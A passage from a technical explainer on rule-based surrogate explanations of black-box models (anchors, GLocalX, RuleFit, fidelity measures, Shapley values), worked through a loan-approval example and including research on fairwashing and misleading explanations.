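One refused applicant has a high income, other debt and no permanent job. If all eight applicants are equally common, the model refuses three-quarters of those with other debt and three-quarters of those without a permanent job, so neither condition is sufficient by itself. The model refuses everyone who meets both, so "if B and not C, refuse" is an anchor, with a support of 1/4.

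For a real model, the algorithm has to estimate precision by sampling. It keeps the features in the rule fixed, varies the others and queries the black box. It starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. To avoid wasting queries on weak candidates, it treats the candidates like slot machines with unknown payouts and draws more samples for those that could still be the best. An anchor must satisfy

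P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the tolerated chance of error, 0.05 in the paper. The algorithm keeps the ten best candidates at each step, so that one bad choice does not ruin the search. The default code for text simplifies the objective and returns the shortest anchor instead of the one with the greatest support, according to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023).

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on models of income, rearrest and loan repayment. One anchor for a loan model was "if the credit score is at most 649, predict a bad loan". Average precision on new cases ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, but the average anchor applied to only 1.1% to 28.6% of cases, depending on the model.

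They also asked 26 students with machine-learning training to predict the outputs of several models. Some saw anchors and others saw explanations from LIME, an earlier method that fits a linear equation around the input. After one explanation of the income model, students with anchors made predictions in only 43.1% of cases, compared with 89.2% for LIME, but 100% of those predictions were right, compared with 68.3% for LIME. For the rearrest model, the two groups were almost equally accurate (97.8% and 98.1%). The clearest benefit of anchors was therefore to show students where an explanation stopped applying.

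The stated precision depends on how the algorithm generates its samples. Suppose only one in 25 high-income applicants has other debt and no permanent job. The rule "if A, approve" then has a precision of 96% and qualifies as an anchor. If all combinations were equally common, its precision would be only 75%. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) notes that anchors rely on perturbed inputs instead of the original data distribution, and proposes rules that avoid this. It also objects that anchors only need to be precise on average, so a rule can be wrong for most inputs in some subgroups. In the example, "if A, approve" is wrong for every high-income applicant with other debt and no permanent job.

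Anchors can also become very long near a decision boundary. In one case, the income model gave a 57% probability that a person earned more than $50,000, and the anchor needed nine conditions. A reader could learn little from it except that the case was borderline. Anchors are also slow to compute. Kozielski and colleagues could finish their comparison with Anchors on only 21 of their 30 data sets. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the method by reusing and adapting rules from earlier explanations.

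### From local rules to a global description

The simplest way to describe a whole model with anchors is to show a selection of them. Ribeiro and colleagues choose a fixed number that together cover as many inputs as possible. For one rearrest model, ten anchors chosen this way covered about half the cases, while a random anchor covered 4.8% on average. The other half had no explanation, and anchors with different outputs can apply to the same input.

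GLocalX merges local rules instead of selecting from them. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, begin with one rule per explained input and treat each as a small rule set of its own. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. It ranks all pairs of rule sets by similarity and draws a batch of data.
2. It merges the most similar pair, using the data to guide the merge.
3. It keeps the result if the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises both poor fit and complexity, is no worse than for the two sets side by side. Otherwise, it tries the next pair.

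The algorithm stops when a single set remains or no merge is worthwhile, then filters the rules. Merging "if A and not B, approve" and "if A and C, approve" into "if A, approve" would remove a rule and three conditions, but it would misclassify one applicant in eight. The BIC determines whether the simplification justifies the errors.

GLocalX assumes that similar inputs have similar explanations, which can be merged into more general ones. Setzu and colleagues report that it imitated several black boxes accurately with small rule sets and matched methods that fit global rules directly. It can also work without the original data, which is useful when a company will release explanations but not its records. The merged rules may be less precise than the originals, so analysts need to measure their fidelity again.

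*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) also builds global rules from local explanations, but it uses frequent itemset mining, which finds combinations that recur in data. The local explanations don't need to be rules and can simply indicate which features mattered for a prediction.

### RuleFit and weighted rules

A rule ensemble adds up the contributions of many rules, so it can produce a score as well as a yes/no answer. *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) introduced the method now known as RuleFit, which generates many candidate rules and then selects and weights them.

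The candidates come from boosted trees, a sequence of small trees in which each tree concentrates on what its predecessors have left unexplained. Friedman and Popescu fit each tree to a random part of the data and vary the trees' sizes, so that the rules range from simple to complex. Every node below the top of a tree becomes a rule, including the nodes in the middle. A tree with t leaves therefore gives 2(t − 1) rules. The four-leaf loan tree gives six:

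- A
- not A
- A and not B
- A and B
- A and B and C
- A and B and not C

Each rule rₖ becomes a variable that is 1 when its conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The prediction is

F(x) = a₀ + Σₖ aₖrₖ(x),

where a₀ is a constant and aₖ is the weight of rule k. RuleFit chooses the constant and weights to minimise

Σᵢ L(yᵢ, F(xᵢ)) + λ Σₖ |aₖ|.

The first part measures prediction error with a loss function L, such as the squared difference. The second part is the LASSO penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, removing those rules from the model. As with CORELS, the result is a surrogate when each yᵢ is the black box's output for xᵢ.

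With approval as 1 and refusal as 0, one exact solution for the loan model is

F = r(A) − r(A and B and not C).

This gives 1 point for a high income and takes it away from applicants who also have other debt and no permanent job. Another exact solution is r(A and not B) + r(A and B and C). The absolute weights sum to 2 in both solutions, so the LASSO penalty is the same. The first reads as a general rule with an exception, and the second as two separate conditions for approval.

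The penalty is heavier for rules with very low or very high support. A 0/1 rule with support s has a standard deviation of √(s(1 − s)), which is 0.5 when the rule applies to half the inputs and about 0.1 when it applies to 1%. To have the same effect on the spread of predictions, the rarer rule needs a weight five times as large, so it incurs five times the penalty. Friedman and Popescu do this deliberately, because rules based on few observations are unreliable. In a surrogate, however, the penalty can eliminate the rule for a rare trigger even when the black box always responds to that trigger. An analyst who suspects such a trigger can raise its support by generating more inputs that contain it.

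*Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (Fokkema, 2017) describes a later implementation that by default grows 500 trees and allows at most three conditions per rule. It removes duplicate rules and complements such as "not A", which adds nothing to a model that already contains "A" and a constant. It also includes the original inputs as linear terms, since rules are a clumsy way to approximate a straight line. On four benchmark data sets, the ensembles were about as accurate as random forests and used fewer variables. RuleFit also calculates an importance score for each rule. RuleSHAP adapts the approach to language models.

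### How to read each format

Rule lists, rule sets and rule ensembles can all be written as a column of if-then statements, but each needs to be read differently.

Only the first matching rule in a list counts, so every rule after the first has an implicit condition that no earlier rule applied. In the three-rule list for the loan model, the second rule is "else if not B, approve". On its own, it would approve all four applicants without other debt, but the model refuses two of them because their income is low.

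In a set, every rule that applies counts, and Kozielski and colleagues resolve conflicts by letting each rule vote with its quality score. For example, a set might contain "if A, approve", with a precision of 0.75, and "if B and not C, refuse", with a precision of 1. Applicants who satisfy neither rule are refused. Voting by precision gives the correct output for all eight applicants. If someone reads the set as a list, the first rule approves the applicant with a high income, other debt and no permanent job (A, B and not C), whom the model refuses.

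In an ensemble, the reader adds the constant and the weights of all the rules that apply. A rule with a positive weight raises the score but does not by itself decide the outcome. In F = r(A) − r(A and B and not C), reading the first term as "if A, approve" again gives the wrong answer for the applicant who meets A and B but not C. Individual terms can also suggest patterns that disappear in the sum. For example, r(A and B) + r(A and not B) appears to involve debt, but it equals r(A), which depends only on income. Fokkema warns that a rule with several variables does not prove that those variables interact in the model, since other rules may cancel the effect.

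Experiments suggest that people misread rule lists more easily than unordered rules. Yuan and colleagues cite a study by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people interpreted unordered if-then rules faster and more accurately than if-then-else lists. This fits the trouble Bastani and colleagues' students had with rule order. Studies that include other formats disagree. One found that tables worked better than trees and lists, while another found that structured if-then-else text worked better than trees and tables for finding the conditions that lead to a given action.

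## What fidelity measures

The methods in the last two sections all try to match the black box's outputs, and fidelity measures how well they succeed. For a black box b, a surrogate s and a population of inputs μ,

fidelity(s, b, μ) = P(s(x) = b(x)) for an input x drawn at random from μ.

Analysts estimate fidelity as the share of a sample on which the surrogate and the model give the same output. The rule "if A, approve; else refuse" disagrees with the loan model on one row of the table, the applicant with a high income, other debt and no permanent job. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the rule's fidelity is 7/8, or 87.5%, even though it ignores debt and employment. If that kind makes up 40% of applicants, fidelity falls to 60%, although the rule and the model are the same.

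For numerical outputs, analysts often report R², the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate captures. For probabilities, Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, uses the average squared difference between the black box's probabilities and the surrogate's. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) also lists fidelity near a single input, fidelity for each output separately, and the fidelity of an individual rule, which is its precision.

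When analysts generate their own inputs, some of those inputs may be impossible. Burger added random noise to records from a US census, and about 73% of the resulting records broke a physical limit, mostly because they contained negative capital gains or losses. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. Resampling real records from similar people produced no violations.

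### Fidelity and accuracy

Accuracy measures how well a model matches the true outcomes, whereas fidelity measures how well a surrogate matches the model. Suppose every applicant with a high income would repay a loan and nobody else would. The rule "if A, approve" is right about all eight applicants and the loan model is right about seven, but the rule's fidelity is still 87.5%.

For yes/no outputs, if a model has accuracy a and a surrogate has fidelity f, the surrogate's accuracy can be anywhere from a + f − 1 to 1 − |a − f|. If both figures are 90%, the surrogate's accuracy can be anywhere from 80% to 100%. It is lowest when the surrogate disagrees with the model only on cases the model gets right.

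In an example from Eshbaugh's *Faithful to What?* (2025), a neural network predicted medical insurance costs with an R² of 0.87. A linear surrogate fitted to the network's predictions captured 92% of their variation, but its R² on the actual costs was only 0.67, lower than the 0.78 of a linear equation fitted directly to those costs.

### Rare outputs

High fidelity is easy to achieve when one output is rare. If a lender's model approves only 10 of 1,000 applicants, a surrogate that refuses everyone agrees with the model 99% of the time. A surrogate that approves eight of those ten applicants, and eight that the model refused, also agrees with it 99% of the time.

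| | Surrogate that refuses everyone | Surrogate that finds eight approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 0 | 8 |
| Only the surrogate approves | 0 | 8 |
| Only the model approves | 10 | 2 |
| Both refuse | 990 | 982 |
| Fidelity | 99% | 99% |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0.63 |

The Matthews correlation coefficient separates them. Let n₁₁ be the number of cases where both approve, n₀₀ the number where both refuse, n₁₀ the number where only the surrogate approves, and n₀₁ the number where only the model approves. Then

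MCC = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √[(n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₀₀ + n₁₀)(n₀₀ + n₀₁)].

It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, with 0 for no association. If a surrogate always gives the same output, the formula becomes 0/0, which analysts conventionally count as 0. Cohen's kappa, an alternative that Kozielski and colleagues mention, subtracts the agreement expected by chance and gives 0 for the first surrogate and 0.61 for the second. Reporting agreement separately for each output is simpler. The first surrogate matches none of the approvals, while the second matches 80% of the approvals and 99.2% of the refusals.

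Another remedy is to compare the surrogate with a trivial reference. Burger defines skill as 1 − D(s)/D(r), where D(s) is the surrogate's disagreement with the black box and D(r) is the reference's. With eight equally common kinds of applicant, "if A, approve" disagrees with the loan model on 1/8 of cases and the reference "refuse everyone" on 3/8, so the skill is 2/3. If applicants with a high income, debt and no permanent job instead make up 40% of cases, and the other seven kinds share the rest equally, "refuse everyone" has a fidelity of 74% and "if A, approve" only 60%. The skill of "if A, approve" then drops to −0.56, but its Matthews coefficient is positive, at 0.42, because the rule approves everyone the model approves. A reader who cares about missed approvals would therefore choose a different surrogate from one who cares about total errors.

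### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

A surrogate can gain fidelity by becoming more complex or by describing fewer inputs. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, use "coverage" for the region that a surrogate is meant to describe, which differs from the coverage of a single rule in sequential covering. The loan model shows how the three quantities trade off when all eight applicants are equally common:

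| Applicants described | Surrogate | Conditions | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | Refuse everyone | 0 | 62.5% |
| All eight | Approve if A | 1 | 87.5% |
| All eight | Approve if A, unless B and not C | 3 | 100% |
| The four without other debt | Approve if A | 1 | 100% |
| The four without a high income | Refuse everyone | 0 | 100% |

For the full population, no surrogate with two conditions exceeds 87.5% fidelity, because every input matters to at least one decision. The three surrogates for all eight applicants form a Pareto frontier, a set of options where improving either fidelity or simplicity worsens the other. Restricting the population moves the frontier, so a simpler rule can reach the same fidelity. Between two surrogates of equal fidelity and complexity, Poyiadzi and colleagues prefer the one with more coverage because it is more general.

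They illustrate this with a neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. They chose one point, drew samples from circles of various sizes around it, and fitted a logistic regression (an equation that outputs a probability) to the network's predictions in each circle. Fidelity generally fell as the circle grew. The coefficient of one input also changed from negative to positive, so an analyst could report opposite effects for the same input depending on the radius. To see how much of the variation came from sampling, they fitted 500 surrogates at each radius. They recommend examining a range of radii instead of choosing one in advance.

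Fidelity can vary within the radius, so reporting the radius is not enough. Burger used similar data and fitted surrogates around 50 points where a network was almost undecided. The average squared difference in probability was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the point. Only 4.3% of the sample lay that close, so the poor fit near the case being explained barely affected the average.

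### Different rules with equal fidelity

Four simple surrogates for the loan model have the same fidelity when all applicants are equally common. Each is wrong about a different applicant:

| Surrogate | The applicant it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Approve if A | High income, debt, no permanent job |
| Approve if A and not B | High income, debt, permanent job |
| Approve if A and C | High income, no debt, no permanent job |
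| Approve if at least two of A, not B and C hold | Low income, no debt, permanent job |

All four have 87.5% fidelity, but they differ on whether debt and employment matter. Tests of RuleSHAP also found that methods with equal fidelity can differ in how well they recover a known rule.

Correlated inputs, which can also make surrogate trees unstable, can make two rules impossible to tell apart. Suppose that people are free of debt if and only if they have a permanent job. "Approve if A and not B" and "approve if A and C" then both have a fidelity of 100%, and no amount of data from this population can separate them. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove the general point in *How do I fool you?* with two inputs that are always equal. The black box approves when the second is at least 0, and the explanation approves when the first is at least 0. They agree on every case that occurs, although the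 explanation names an input that the black box never uses.

Real data contain near-copies of this kind. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) describes two rules learned from different parts of a heart-disease data set. The rules used partly different measurements, and only one included blood pressure, but 92% of the patients who met either rule met both. In another test, after a perimeter measurement was removed, the algorithm rebuilt a rule from the radius and related features, and the new rule overlapped with the original by 86%. These rules came from models trained directly on outcomes, not from surrogates.

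For each of 250 people, Burger used nearby records to fit a local linear surrogate for a random forest that predicted income. Burger then shuffled some or all of the features across those records and refitted the surrogate. Its most important feature changed in 16% to 20% of cases, while the error on separate test records barely changed (0.0064 to 0.0066). Drawing a new sample alone changed the most important feature in 8% of cases, so sampling noise accounts for part of the effect.

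### Searching for a surrogate that looks fair

If many surrogates fit about equally well, a company can pick the most flattering. In *Fairwashing*, Ulrich Aïvodji and five co-authors test how far this can go. They imagine a group of people who sue over a model's decisions and receive a rule list as an explanation. Their program, LaundryML, adds an unfairness term to the CORELS objective and searches for lists that minimise

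(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λK,

Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable outputs, and a larger β puts more weight on reducing it.

The black boxes were random forests that predicted income and reoffending. For each data set, the researchers generated 50 rule lists under each of 12 settings. They kept the lists with at most half the forest's unfairness and chose the most faithful of these.

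| Prediction | Groups compared | Forest's unfairness | List's unfairness | List's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | Black and white defendants | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

Gender fell from second to last in a ranking of the features that influenced the income predictions, and race fell from fifth to thirteenth for reoffending. An auditor would have good reason to reject the reoffending list, which disagrees with the forest about a quarter of the defendants. The income list is more worrying. A surrogate can change a group's rate of favourable outputs only by disagreeing with the model about members of that group. But lowering the gap between the two groups' rates from 13 to 5.8 percentage points requires disagreement rates that add up to only 7.2 points, which is possible with a fidelity of 91%.

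Explanations for individuals were easier to manipulate. For each of 2,634 women whom the income model had placed in the lower bracket, the program searched for a rule list that fitted the model's outputs for similar people. With β at 0.9, it found a list for every woman that gave her the same output as the model and had no measured unfairness.

Testing the list on people outside the suing group may not reveal manipulation. The 2019 experiments found slightly lower fidelity for those people, which suggested that such a test could work. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) repeated the attack on four data sets with several kinds of black box and surrogate, and found similar fidelity and unfairness inside and outside the suing group. Logistic-regression surrogates less than half as unfair as the black box had fidelity above 81% on the reoffending data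 and above 90% on the other three data sets. Some also closely matched black boxes they had not been built to imitate. One agreed with the neural network it was built to imitate on 95% of cases, and with three other models on 93% to 95%.

### Misleading explanations and trust

An explanation with perfect fidelity can still give a false impression of which inputs matter, as the example with two equal inputs shows. Lakkaraju and Bastani measured how such impressions affect users. They asked 47 law students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted the model to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

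The researchers then used records of about 32,000 defendants to build a model that did the opposite, relying on race and gender and ignoring the two features that the students wanted. They fitted three rule sets to its outputs. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the rule sets, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
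|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with both the unwanted and the wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with neither | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

The students knew that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those whose explanation didn't mention race or gender still trusted the model. Only about ten people saw each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The gap between 10% and 88% is still far larger than a fidelity difference of less than one percentage point could plausibly explain, and the students' written reasons also focused on race and gender.

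### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Rules that agree on current applicants may disagree on future ones. In the population where debt and permanent jobs never occur together, "approve if A and C" matches the loan model perfectly. If the bank starts receiving applications from people with high incomes, no debt and no permanent job, the rule will refuse all of these applicants, while the model will approve them.

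Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found similar failures in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They simplified the network itself instead of fitting a new model to its outputs. Specifically, they simplified the vectors that control attention, the operation by which a transformer selects which earlier symbols to use, and compared the simplified network with the original.

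The first networks learned to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. With the attention vectors reduced to four dimensions, the simplified network made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified version often made different predictions. Another simplification, which put all attention on a single symbol, was slightly more accurate than the original on sequences nested more deeply than in training, where the original got about 75% right. An analyst relying on these simplified versions would have underestimated how well the network handled new patterns and overestimated how well it handled deeper nesting.

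Larger networks trained on Java code gave a similar result. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but the match did not worsen on more deeply nested Java. The gap was largest for one attention component that seemed to copy earlier words. After the researchers simplified it, the two versions agreed on 75% of repeated words in Java and as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. The researchers suggest that simplification keeps the strongest patterns, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and drops weaker ones that matter mainly for unfamiliar inputs. These networks were still small, and each test changed only one component.

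Eshbaugh found a comparable drop for an ordinary surrogate. A network was trained to predict house prices in middle-income areas of California, and a linear surrogate captured about 65% of the variation in its predictions there. In the lowest-income tenth of areas, the figure was 29%. In the highest-income tenth, it was again about 65%, which hid a sharp decline in the network's own accuracy. The surrogate predicted actual prices in those areas better than the network did.

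### Checks and their limits

Testing a surrogate on held-out data shows whether it has merely memorised its sample, but is weak evidence about rare cases. If a surrogate agrees with the black box on all of 1,000 random inputs, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, so the test could miss a rare trigger. Held-out data also does not expose deliberate selection, as the 2021 fairwashing experiments found.

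Analysts can also measure fidelity separately for different groups. *Washing the Unwashable* (Shamsabadi et al., 2022) uses differences in fidelity between groups to detect fairwashing, and reports that these differences are significantly larger for manipulated surrogates than for honest ones. But any imperfect surrogate will show some difference, and *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that no method can eliminate fairwashing in general. The check also requires someone to choose the right groups, and a surrogate that matches every output will pass it even if it misstates which features matter.

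Data from a different distribution can distinguish rules that agree on the usual population. With access to the loan model, an analyst could submit an invented applicant with a high income, debt and a permanent job, and see that "approve if A and not B" is wrong. This test works only for combinations of features that the analyst thinks of and can submit. Some combinations may be impossible, so the model's response to them may not matter.

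Fitting several surrogates helps show how much the explanation depends on arbitrary choices. Aïvodji and colleagues propose calculating the range of unfairness among all surrogates above a given fidelity. The range was wider for the income data than for the reoffending data, so an explanation that makes an income model look fair deserves more suspicion. Lakkaraju and Bastani let another six students explore different explanations of the bail model, including ones organised by race and gender, and only one trusted the model. That is encouraging, but the group was tiny, and a company that controls access to the model can decide which explanations people see.

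Reporting coverage shows where a surrogate applies and how many inputs it leaves unexplained, but the surrogate can still disagree with the black box within that region. Cynthia Rudin's objection that a surrogate must misrepresent its black box somewhere therefore applies whenever fidelity is below 100%. At 100%, the surrogate matches every output, but models with identical outputs can still compute them differently.

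## Shapley values applied to rules

Fidelity describes a surrogate as a whole, not how much each rule contributes or which condition matters most within a rule. Researchers often measure these contributions with Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory and divide a joint payoff among players. To apply them to rules, an analyst must define the players and the payoff. Depending on the method, the players are the conditions in one rule, whole rules, or attribute values that appear across many rules. These choices produce different scores, which people often confuse.

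### The Shapley value

Suppose n players can form groups, and v(S) is the payoff that the group S would earn by itself. The Shapley value of player i, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all groups S that don't include i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is the player's marginal contribution, the amount that i adds by joining S. The first bracket is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore a player's average marginal contribution over all orders.

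Rozemberczki and Sarkar (2021), in *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games*, list four axioms that it satisfies:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the payoff of the full group (minus the payoff of the empty group, if that isn't zero).
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group have the same value.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group has a value of 0.
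- Linearity: when two games are added together, each player's value is the sum of that player's values in the separate games.

No other way of sharing the payoff satisfies all four.

### SHAP

SHAP treats a model's input features as the players. The payoff v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep the values of the case being explained and the other features take their values from a set of background cases. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) traces the use of Shapley values in explaining models to the early 2000s. A 2017 paper by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularized the approach under the name SHAP.

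The model refuses an applicant with a high income, other debt and no permanent job. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, and the background is the eight rows of the loan table, weighted equally, so the average output is 3/8. Fixing income first raises the average to 3/4, because the model approves three of the four applicants with a high income. Fixing the debt next lowers it to 1/2, and fixing the lack of a permanent job lowers it to 0. The table gives the contributions for all six orders.

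| Joining order | High income | Other debt | No permanent job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, job | 3/8 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| Income, job, debt | 3/8 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| Debt, income, job | 1/4 | −1/8 | −1/2 |
| Debt, job, income | 0 | −1/8 | −1/4 |
| Job, income, debt | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/8 |
| Job, debt, income | 0 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| Average | 5/24 | −7/24 | −7/24 |

The three averages are the SHAP scores. They sum to −3/8, the difference between this applicant's output of 0 and the average output of 3/8.

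A model with n features has 2ⁿ groups of features to evaluate, so exact scores are impractical to compute for most large models. The SHAP software estimates the scores by sampling, and fast exact algorithms exist only for restricted types of model.

### Conditions as players

Rule ensembles are among the models that allow exact calculation of Shapley values. Their output is a weighted sum of rules, so by linearity an analyst can score the features within each rule separately and add up the results. *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel, 2025) derives a closed formula for the Shapley values of a single rule.

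Let the rule have weight a, and let there be n background cases. For each background case t, let w be the number of the rule's conditions that t fails, and let u be the number that the explained case x fails. Rearranged, the formula for condition j is

φⱼ(x) = (a/n) Σₜ cⱼ(t),

where cⱼ(t) is

- u! (w − 1)! / (u + w)! if t fails condition j and x meets it,
- −w! (u − 1)! / (u + w)! if x fails condition j and t meets it,
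- 0 if both meet condition j, or if x and t fail any condition in common.

When x meets every condition, u is 0 and the first expression becomes 1/w. For each background case, the conditions it fails then share one unit of credit equally.

Suppose 90% of background applicants have other debt, 10% have no permanent job, and the two are independent. The rule "B and not C", with a weight of 1, applies to 9% of them. An applicant who meets both conditions differs from the background as follows:

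| Background applicants | Share | Credit to "B" | Credit to "not C" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail only "B" | 1% | 0.01 | 0 |
| Fail only "not C" | 81% | 0 | 0.81 |
| Fail both | 9% | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Meet both | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 0.055 | 0.855 |

The missing job gets nearly all the credit because it distinguishes this applicant from the others. The scores sum to 0.91, the difference between the rule's value of 1 for this applicant and its average of 0.09.

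RuleFit divides the credit differently. Friedman and Popescu define the importance of rule k for an input x as |aₖ| × |rₖ(x) − sₖ|, where sₖ is the rule's support, and split it equally among the features in the rule. Here, debt and employment would get 0.455 each. The global importance of a rule is

Iₖ = |aₖ| √(sₖ(1 − sₖ)),

which is the root mean square of the local scores. A rule and its complement get the same importance, since either could replace the other in the sum. The local version is useful for rare triggers. A rule with a weight of 1 that applies to 1% of inputs has a global importance of only 0.1, but its local importance is 0.99 wherever it applies. Friedman and Popescu suggest averaging the local scores over a chosen region, such as the inputs with the highest predictions.

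Equal splitting and absolute values both cause problems when the aim is to score features. Spadaccini and colleagues give a counterexample with three independent features, each following a standard bell curve. They compare two models, in which I(…) is 1 when the conditions in brackets hold and 0 otherwise:

F = x₁ + I(x₁ < −1) + I(x₂ < 3 and x₃ ≥ 0)

G = x₁ + I(x₃ ≥ 0)

In F, the rule for x₁ partly cancels the linear term, so x₁ should matter less than in G. RuleFit assigns it more importance instead, because the method adds the absolute values. The condition x₂ < 3 almost always holds, so x₂ has almost no influence on F. RuleFit still gives x₂ half of the last rule's importance, which leaves x₃ with about half of what it gets in G.

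The loan model has the same problem. One exact ensemble was r(A) − r(A and B and not C). For the refused applicant, the first rule gives income a Shapley value of 1/2. The second gives each of its three conditions −7/24, so the total for income is 5/24, as in the table of joining orders. RuleFit adds 1/2 and 7/24 and gives income an importance of 19/24. Its global scores also depend on which of two equivalent ensembles the analyst happens to have fitted:

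| Ensemble | Income | Debt | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(A) − r(A and B and not C) | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| r(A and not B) + r(A and B and C) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The SHAP scores are the same for both because they depend only on the model's outputs, so they cannot be used to distinguish two models that produce identical outputs in different ways.

A feature's score does not show whether it acts alone or together with another. Debt and the missing job each score −7/24, but a reader can't tell from these scores that the model refuses high-income applicants only when both are present. Spadaccini and colleagues therefore also compute interaction scores, which are based on the joint effect of two features minus the sum of their separate effects. For debt and the missing job, this difference is −1/8 when income is unknown and −1/4 when it is known to be high. The interaction score is the average,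 −3/16, so together the two lower the chance of approval by more than the sum of their separate effects.

Shapley values can also divide a rule's precision, instead of its output, among its conditions. Greco, Słowiński and Stefanowski's *Evaluating importance of conditions in the set of discovered rules* (2007), published a decade before SHAP, measures each condition's contribution to the confidence (another word for precision) of a single rule, then extends the measure to a whole set of rules. A 2020 lecture by Stefanowski, *Interpretacja predykcji metod ML i DM*, covers this work alongside SHAP. RuleXAI, a software package for explaining rules, uses a modified Shapley index for the same purpose. According to RuleXAI's *theoretical basis*, a negative value means that a condition is at least partly redundant.

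The rule "if A and B and C, approve" shows how this happens. With no conditions, "approve" is right for 3/8 of applicants, and with all three it is always right. The standard Shapley formula divides this gain of 5/8 into 5/12 for A, −1/12 for B and 7/24 for C. B, the debt condition, never makes approval more likely, and "if A and C, approve" is already always right.

### Rules as players

When whole rules are the players, a weighted sum is easy to divide. If an absent rule takes its average value, rule k always contributes the same amount, whatever the order:

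φₖ(x) = aₖ(rₖ(x) − sₖ).

For the refused applicant, r(A) has a score of 1 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/2 and r(A and B and not C) has a score of −1 × (1 − 1/8) = −7/8. The total is again −3/8. Friedman and Popescu's local importance is the absolute value of a rule's score, so for whole rules it matches the Shapley value except for the sign. Their method goes wrong only when it divides a rule's importance among its features.

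In a rule list, a rule's contribution depends on which other rules are present. Suppose the payoff is fidelity to the loan model over all eight applicants, and an absent rule is deleted from the list.

| Rules present | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| None (approve everyone) | 3/8 |
| If not A, refuse | 7/8 |
| If B and not C, refuse | 5/8 |
| Both | 1 |

The income rule adds 1/2 if it comes first and 3/8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 7/16. The rule about debt and employment adds 1/4 if it comes first and 1/8 if it comes second, so its value is 3/16. The two values sum to the full gain of 5/8.

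A simpler test is to delete each rule separately from the finished list and record the drop in fidelity. The drops are 3/8 and 1/8, which leaves 1/8 of the gain unassigned. That 1/8 comes from the applicant with a low income, other debt and no permanent job. Either rule alone would refuse this applicant, so deleting one changes nothing and neither gets the credit. The Shapley value divides this credit equally between the two rules.

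Rozemberczki and Sarkar use a similar game for classifiers that vote, and it would also suit a rule set that settles conflicts by voting. A group of classifiers earns 1 if its votes for the correct answer reach a threshold and 0 otherwise. They average each classifier's Shapley values over many cases, use the averages to choose small, accurate ensembles, and find that deliberately misleading classifiers receive low values. They also score a reversed game that rewards votes for a wrong answer. Complex classifiers often contributed heavily to both correct and incorrect decisions, which a single score for overall usefulness would hide.

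### Attribute values as players

*SHARQ* (Ben-Efraim, Davidson and Somech, 2024) scores attribute values, such as "unmarried", by their contribution to a large set of association rules, which describe values that often occur together in data. The rules describe a black box only if one of the attributes is the black box's output.

The payoff of a group of attribute values is the score of the best rule that contains exactly those values, or 0 if there isn't one. A rule's score is √(support × lift). Support is here the share of records that match the whole rule, and lift is how many times more often the two sides of the rule occur together than they would if they were independent. The paper's example uses four rules from Adult, a data set of US census records:

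| If | Then | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Age 44–53, works 40–50 hours, unmarried | Income at least $50,000 | 1.05 |
| Age 44–53, works 40–50 hours | Income at least $50,000 | 1.02 |
| Income under $50,000 | Age 31–44 | 1.05 |
| Income under $50,000 | Age 31–44, unmarried | 0.70 |

"Unmarried" looks dispensable because it raises one rule's score by only 0.03 and lowers another's by 0.35. Two simpler measures don't show this because each gives the same result for all six values. The best rule containing any given value scores 1.05, and deleting every rule that contains it leaves the best score unchanged.

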